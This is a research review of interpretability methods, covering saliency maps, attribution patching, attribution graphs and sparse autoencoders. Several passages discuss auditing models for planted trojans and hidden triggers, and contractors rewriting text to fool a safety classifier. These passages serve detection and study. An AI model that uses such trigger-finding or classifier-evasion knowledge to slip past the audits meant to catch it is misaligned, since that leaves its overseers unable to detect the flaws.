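*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses as its main example an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. To study such cases, the team trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to a planted cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

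The table gives mean SSIM values for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the child's stage of development.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
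| Flawed and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The flawed network's maps mark the tag fairly well, but so do the maps of a normal network that does not use the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the mask better with the normal network (0.76) than with the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag therefore does not prove that the network relies on it. With the blurred background, every method had trouble even when the team knew where to look.

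If the engineer has no tagged images, she has to spot something odd in the maps of ordinary ones. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the flaw then, but their figures clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the SSIM between the flawed and the normal network's maps was between 0.2 and 0.4, which counts as weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the maps of two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the flaw.

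*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue, and according to its subtitle, some may. But a measurable difference between two networks is of limited use to an engineer who has only the flawed one.

The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. The participants then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, with one of three kinds of explanation or none.

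- SmoothGrad represented the saliency maps.
- TCAV tests how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag". The user has to choose the concept and supply example images of it.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affected the model's performance on the image in question.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
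|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model, although each group given an explanation had a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the group given none. When people were warned that there might be a cue, only the TCAV group rejected the model, and the median for SmoothGrad stayed at 3. TCAV can test only the concepts that someone has thought of, so it would not have helped the engineer with the knee X-rays unless she already suspected the tag.

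### Predicting what the model will do

Explanations might also help people predict a model's outputs, which a person who understands the model should be able to do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with models that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and predicted from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

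They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME was the closest to a saliency map. It alters the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as scores. The others included short rules and comparisons with typical examples.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. Half the model's answers in this test were wrong, so participants could not do well just by giving the right answer. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. They made this prediction before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. The 2,166 responses came from students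 with some training in computing or statistics.

LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income records, with a margin of error of about 9, and by 1 point on film reviews, with a margin of nearly 10. The only other clear gain was in the counterfactual test, where explanations based on typical examples added 9.5 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, some on overlapping data. About one in 20 would look significant by chance, so the two positive results need repeating. The wide margins also mean the study could have missed real benefits.

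One of the counterfactual items shows how a list of scores can fail. The model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. LIME's explanation of the original sentence included all three replaced words, but their weights were below 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91. A reader could not have guessed from these weights that changing the words would reverse the answer.

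Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8, although it had hardly improved predictions there. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against judging explanations by how convincing people find them, though the study measured usefulness and did not directly measure faithfulness.

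### Two cases in which attribution helped

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see a face. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that reach the right answer through an unintended cue.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used saliency maps to show that an image classifier recognised horse photographs by a source tag printed on them. The flaw came from the data, and nobody had planted it. Using the tag would have raised the classifier's score on a test set drawn from the same collection.

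The other success involved a text classifier. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write adversarial examples, here snippets that the classifier should have flagged but did not. The contractors rewrote each snippet until its score fell below 0.05. An editing tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients, and clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Because the list showed at once whether an edit would work, a misleading highlight wasted only a few seconds of the contractor's time. The list may have helped more than the gradients did, though.

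Adebayo and colleagues attribute the conflict between such successes and the disappointing user studies to what the users knew. They argue that explanations have often exposed cues that someone already suspected, but struggle with unexpected ones. Their own study fits this view for TCAV but not for SmoothGrad, whose users did no better with a warning. The source tag also fits the view poorly, since it is hard to see why anyone would have suspected it beforehand.

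The user's ability to recognise the flaw on sight seems to matter more than prior suspicion. A printed tag has nothing to do with whether an image shows a horse, and anyone can test its role by cropping it out. The blurred backgrounds in the 2022 study were also visible, but they did not look like something a network could use. Prior suspicion still helps the user choose which images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected cue by drawing maps for images that contain it and for the class it is tied to.

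### Casper's argument about unfamiliar inputs

Casper and colleagues have a more general objection, which would apply even to a perfectly faithful saliency map.

1. An attribution method needs an input and scores only the features in it.
2. It can therefore expose a flaw only if the user already has an input that contains the feature responsible.
3. A user with such inputs may learn just as much by looking at how the model handles them.
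4. Many of the failures that matter after deployment come from features that are missing from the available data.
5. Attribution therefore adds little to the search for such failures.

Premise 3 is the weakest. It works for trojans, where the user can see that the model has classified a wallet as an orangutan. It works less well for the source tag, because the classifier labelled the tagged photographs correctly and its outputs would not have looked wrong. A patient user might still have found the tag by comparing photographs that the classifier got right with ones it got wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in which attribution helped people less than example images did. But when a model is right for the wrong reason, a map can at least point to a problem that doesn't show up in a test score.

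The contractors' rewriting tool is a partial exception to premise 2, because gradients on an existing snippet helped them find new snippets that fooled the classifier. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this kind of work but reply that it only guides a search near the starting input. Their reply is fair, since a contractor who changes a few words at a time is unlikely to arrive at a trigger unrelated to the original text.

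The argument holds for a trigger that appears nowhere in the data, because no map of an untagged X-ray can highlight a tag. At most, the maps of ordinary inputs might look odd in some unexplained way, and the 2022 study gives little reason to expect that people would notice.

Casper and colleagues prefer feature synthesis, which starts from the wrong answer and constructs images or patches that produce it, so the user needs no examples of the trigger. They tested nine such methods on 12 trojans, with 100 people judging the images from each method. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even the best methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a texture of elephant skin.

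The team concludes that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information. The comparison is indirect, since they scored the saliency maps by correlation and the synthesized images by people's answers. The participants also chose from eight options that included the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have such a list.

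## Gradient attribution inside language models

The formulas behind saliency maps also work on a network's internal activations. Researchers can score an attention head, a neuron or a connection between two components by how much it contributed to the output, just as they would score a pixel. Engineers had already used similar scores to decide which parts of a network to prune (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024). In 2022 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast way to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour.

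Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that the formula is essentially identical to gradient times input with a baseline input. Much of this work comes from alignment research. An OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship and an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported Hanna and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

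### Replacing one activation at a time

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, a slower experiment that needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In the much-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task, the clean prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely continuations.

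The researcher also chooses an output measure. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The experiment then has four steps.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the output measure.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
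4. Take the change in the output measure as the effect of that activation.

If overwriting one head's output removes the preference for "Mary", the head carried information about which name appeared twice. Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the answer.

Every activation needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections between components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

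### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one calculation. For an activation z and an output measure L,

estimated change in L = (z_corrupted − z_clean) · ∂L/∂z

where the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean activation, all the way to the corrupted one.

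This assumption can fail completely. For example, the measure could be (a − 2)², with a clean activation of 2 and a corrupted activation of 0. Its gradient is 2(a − 2).

| Method | Calculation | Change in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | (0 − 2)² − (2 − 2)² | 4 |
| Attribution patching | gradient at 2 is 0, times (0 − 2) | 0 |
| Average gradient at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 | −1.5 × (0 − 2) | 3 |
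| Average gradient over the whole path | −2 × (0 − 2) | 4 |

Attribution patching misses the whole effect because the measure's gradient is zero at the clean point. Averaging gradients along the path, as integrated gradients does, recovers it. With m evenly spaced points that end at the clean value, the estimate is 4(m − 1)/m, so four points give 3 and five give 3.2. Using the gradient at the corrupted activation instead overestimates the effect. That gradient is −4, which predicts a change of −8 when the real change is −4.

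The KL divergence is a popular measure of how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero without patching and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses measures such as the logit difference instead.

### Good circuits from poor estimates

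Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to connections (edges) between components. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps the ones with the largest scores as the circuit. They compared it with ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches, on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. The tasks were IOI; Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year so that a war ends after it began; and docstring, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

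EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP's results seem surprising because it only estimates the effects of patching, which ACDC measures directly. Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were not very accurate. On the docstring task, they correlated weakly with the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the output measure levelled off as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

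The method can therefore find most of a circuit while getting the size of individual effects badly wrong, because selecting a circuit only requires that the important edges score higher than the rest. But the hand-made circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, and none exist for behaviours that people do not yet understand.

Some later users of attribution patching have drawn a stronger conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to locate neurons, and argues that the method's near-best score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark confirms that it approximates real interventions well. But the docstring result shows that a method can score well at finding circuits without approximating interventions well.

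### Components that the estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching as a filter, ranking components by estimated effect and then running real patches on the top of the list. The real patches remove false positives, which have a high estimate but little real effect, but they can't find false negatives, which have a large effect but rank too low to be patched. For someone searching a model for dangerous behaviour, these missed components are the greater worry.

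They compared estimates with real patches on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found two common causes of false negatives.

Gradient attribution can fail when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query from the receiving position with a key from each position it can attend to. If one position already has nearly all the attention weight, slightly changing its key barely affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping in a different key could move the weight elsewhere. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the new key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

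Cancellation also hides effects. Suppose a component raises the output measure by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time keeps the two parts from cancelling, and the absolute values of the resulting estimates are then averaged. This takes one backward pass per layer. In a factual-recall example, it greatly improved the ranking of the three neurons that the original estimate had missed most badly. But one of the three had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why the estimate had missed it.

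Plain attribution patching still found the important components with less compute than every alternative that Kramár and colleagues tried, and the corrected version missed fewer of them. The method worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated snippets of text than on carefully matched prompts. To check for remaining false negatives, they patch random groups of low-ranked components and calculate how large an effect could still be hidden among them. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so it is less reliable where components can substitute for one another, like the two inputs of max(a, b).

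### Integrated gradients, and circuits that overlap but do not work

Hanna and colleagues took their fix for flat gradients from the feature attribution literature. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. They tested it on GPT-2 small with six tasks, including IOI, Greater-Than, naming the country a given capital belongs to, and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

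Instead of comparing the results with hand-made circuits, they tested whether each circuit could do the task without the rest of the network. They ran the model on the clean prompt but fed every edge outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. They then scored the circuit as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is its performance, b is the whole model's performance on the clean prompt and b′ its performance on the corrupted one. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Hanna and colleagues call this faithfulness, in a narrower sense than a faithful explanation, since a circuit could reproduce the output and still leave out components that normally matter.

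EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks, leading by about 0.1 on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 on capitals. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuit did not work at all until it contained 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the essential edge from the input to the first non-attention block, and many of the heads it selected received no input from inside the circuit. On IOI, neither method exceeded about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

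EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the real effects of patching than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and they agreed more with real patching about the top 50 or so edges. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking over all edges was worse. One likely reason is that EAP-IG blends whole prompts, which changes every activation at once, whereas the average in the (a − 2)² example moves a single activation and holds the rest fixed. Blending prompts takes much less compute, but the average is no longer guaranteed to recover the real effect.

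Hanna and colleagues also ran the circuit for one task on another. The capital–country circuit and the circuit for hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly (0.86), but mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. At intermediate overlap, the result depends on which edges the circuits share, and a single missing edge can break a circuit that otherwise matches the reference well.

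Researchers have kept looking for better integration paths, as they did for saliency maps. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, for one IOI edge, the gradient was nearly zero in the first and last fifth of the straight path. Their method uses the model's gradients to bend the path, and they report that it improves faithfulness by up to 17.7% on three sizes of GPT-2.

### Errors on newer and larger models

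Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of real effects.

Zhang and Wang also proposed a correction that uses the second derivative, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. In the (a − 2)² example, the second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4 to the estimate of 0 and gives the exact answer. Real networks are not quadratic, so they can also divide the path into several steps and correct each one. The table shows some of their results as percentage errors. In the factual task, the model must supply a known fact, and the corrupted prompts contain one random token.

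| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

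The correction works well on most of the IOI tests, although a single step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse. It barely helps on the factual task, where the best method still left errors of 32% to 64% across the five models Zhang and Wang tested.

Such errors can change which heads are included in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest actual effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, outside a circuit of 20 heads. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also flag an estimate as possibly unreliable when the correction is large relative to the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, this method flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

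Correcting one attention head reportedly takes at least two backward passes, while a real patch takes one forward pass. It therefore seems simpler to run the real patch on the flagged heads, as Kramár and colleagues do with the top of their list.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, and they consider local repairs, such as recomputing the attention weights, to be incomplete. They disagree less than it seems with Kramár and colleagues, who found the attention problem in keys and queries, which feed straight into the softmax. Zhang and Wang scored the outputs of whole heads and did not include the earlier method in their comparison.

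Attribution patching's accuracy on one model is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the effects it estimated with the real effects of patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for changing directions in the instructions than for any other change tested, but the real patches had a negative effect.

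### What a comparison with real patches leaves open

Researchers could find all these errors because attribution patching, unlike a saliency map, has a definite target, which is the result of the real patch. Once a researcher has chosen the two prompts and the output measure, that result is fixed, and anyone with access to the model can compute it. The corrupted prompt serves as the baseline input, but it is ordinary text, which is easier to defend than a black image or an all-zero word embedding.

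The comparison cannot show whether the prompts and the measure were well chosen, and patching can also create illusions. Suppose the clean prompt names Tirana and the corrupted one names Brasilia. A component that detects capital cities in general activates about equally in both runs, so overwriting its activation changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that component to answer. Black pixels received no attribution against a black baseline for the same reason. If the corrupted prompt named a river instead, patching the component might have a large effect.

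Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite several studies in which different corrupted prompts for the same task led to different circuits. They propose a method that uses no corrupted prompts and looks for directions shared by the gradients of several paraphrases. They report that it does about as well as the EAP methods or better on twelve tasks in two small models. Their scoring still depends on corrupted activations, because they measure how quickly performance changes as they corrupt the top-ranked components.

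On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Hanna and colleagues found a large gap between gradient-based and patched circuits when they measured the output with the logit difference, but not with KL divergence. The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. Kramár and colleagues consider this a drawback when several continuations are reasonable.

Researchers usually average effects over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that responded only to one name, and averaging makes these look unimportant. An auditor who wants to find a rare trigger would need a prompt that contains it. Casper and colleagues raised the same difficulty about saliency maps.

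### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching finds where in a network something happens, but a high-scoring neuron or head may not represent anything a person can name. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace a model's computation through more interpretable units, starting with an 18-layer model. Each resulting attribution graph covers a single prompt and uses these units as nodes.

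The units are latents, as in a sparse autoencoder, but they come from a transcoder, which is trained to approximate a network block's output from the block's input. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents take the activations at one layer as input and help reproduce the outputs of the non-attention blocks (MLPs) at that layer and every later one.

To build a graph, researchers first replace the MLPs with the transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes three further changes they then make for the prompt.

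- They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and the node supplies exactly the missing amount.
- They freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
- They freeze the denominators that the network uses to rescale its activations.

With the active latents also fixed, the model becomes linear around this prompt. The influence of a latent s on a later latent t is then

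attribution from s to t = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the weight of all the linear routes between them. This is gradient times input again, and because the model is now linear, neither saturation nor cancellation can distort it. The risk of error moves from the attribution to the replacement model.

Researchers check a graph by changing a latent in the original model and seeing whether the output responds as the graph predicts. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* supports this for several publicly available models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) of whether models plan rhymes. The study set two conditions in advance. The model has to represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation has to influence what the model writes. Either condition could have failed,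 so this is a stronger test than changing a latent that already appears important in the graph.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to a word, which Kamath and colleagues later tried to explain. The error nodes are specific to one prompt, so a graph may not hold for others. People still have to select and group the latents. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that reads both images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph, and they could choose a plausible explanation over a faithful one.

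Other groups have since worked with the method, though not always independently. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions by researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, but Anthropic's own staff also took part.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the local replacement model matches the original exactly because its error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the latents are right. A transcoder with random weights would match the original just as exactly, with the error nodes responsible for nearly all of the match. The review also reports that, in a related method, the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

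A more demanding test leaves out the error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran this test on the image generator FLUX.1, replacing all 32 of its MLPs with transcoders at once and generating images for 512 prompts. The images were not identical to the originals but had qualitatively the same content, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. A random transcoder should fail this test badly. However, similar images don't prove that the modified model produces them by the same steps as the original, and the result may not carry over to language models.

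## Sparse autoencoders compared with random controls

The latents in an attribution graph come from a trained dictionary, and the language model may not compute with the same units. Transcoders share this problem with the older sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers have mostly judged SAEs by a few standard scores. In 2025 and 2026, two teams checked those scores with random controls, one by randomizing the language model and the other by randomizing parts of the SAE.

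### Activations as sums of a few directions

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network layer represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Only a few concepts are present at any moment, so an activation x is a sum of a few directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is a list of n numbers, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the strengths a are zero. The hypothesis would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

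An SAE tries to find the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a strength z for each latent, usually with a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Its decoder then adds up one direction d per latent, plus a constant c:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises latent activity, and λ sets how heavily.

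Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs it perfectly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8λ. A dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it perfectly with one latent at a strength of 2, at a penalty of 2λ, so training favors the second dictionary. The objective does not depend on whether the network uses (0.6, 0.8) as a unit.

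Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

Researchers commonly report four scores.

- Reconstruction: the explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.
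- Automated interpretability: a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active.
- Sparse probing: the tester picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone.
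- Causal editing: the tester replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone.

None of the four compares the latents with the directions that the network really uses, because nobody knows those.

### An early control that found a gap

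In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, so they relied partly on inspection. A team member rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

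This shows that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they might still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To check, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained another SAE on the resulting random model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of computer code or mathematical typesetting that the team could not interpret. The team concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

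That judgement also came from inspection, and the team invited readers to browse the latents themselves. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automated interpretability scores separated the trained and random one-layer models too.

Bricken and colleagues' second argument applies to one latent at a time. An SAE learns only from activations, not from what the model does with them afterwards, so if a latent has a sensible effect on the output, that effect must come from the model. One latent was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. When the team set this latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

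A closely matching latent also appeared in a second transformer trained from a different random initialization. This match is weaker evidence because both models learned from the same text, which might explain the similarity.

### Randomizing the language model

Heap and colleagues extended the random-model control to deeper networks, citing the 2018 randomization tests as precedent. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension and kept 32 latents active at a time. They compared each trained model with three randomized versions.

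- The first had the model's original weights from before training, which Pythia's developers had published.
- The second had new random weights throughout. Each matrix kept the mean and variance of its trained version.
- The third was the same, but it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

They also ran a noise control on the trained model, in which they replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared. They expected descriptions of the resulting latents to be no better than guesses.

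To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 latents per SAE and had a language model describe each one. They then marked tokens in new passages and had the language model judge, from the description, whether the right tokens were marked. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The randomized versions of the smallest models had relatively low scores, which fits the gap Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. Reconstruction scores for the randomized models were also mostly closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data on two models, and when they varied the dictionary size.

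Interpretability scores did not track reconstruction quality well either. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE but had similar interpretability scores.

### Single words and wider concepts

Another measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

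H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. When a latent in a randomized model responded to many tokens, its description usually predicted its activity poorly. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

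The published examples show that some latents respond to a single word, which the average score concealed. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent responds to the word "papers", and its description is about papers. In a version with new random weights, another responds to "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" or "Tony Stark". The language model described this latent as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, which is wrong, though plausible for "Tony Stark". The trained model has single-word latents too, including one for "Security" in its first layer.

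A random network can produce such latents because it still gives every token a fixed embedding. Suppose the embeddings are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the strengths z are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W then produces Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse strengths. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks with a ReLU, and found that an SAE could often represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They leave open how much of the result comes from preserving sparse structure and how much from increasing sparsity.

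Random convolutional layers similarly pass on the edges of a photograph, and people recognised the bird in the resulting maps. With SAEs, the random network passes on the word, and a language model recognises it. The SAE's features may even describe the random network accurately, because that network carries the identity of each word from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which resembles Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the saliency tests.

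Heap and colleagues report a different result for chess models, where Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so sparse structure in text already lines up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Another likely reason is that researchers can check a chess latent against facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3, and a latent that encodes only the last move would not predict those facts well.

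### Directions that the experimenters chose

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time. For each true direction, they measured the cosine similarity to the closest latent, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

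In the simplest version, every direction was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka all explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Only three of the 3,200 directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible.

The second version was more realistic because some directions were much more common than others, ranging from about 6% of activations to about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

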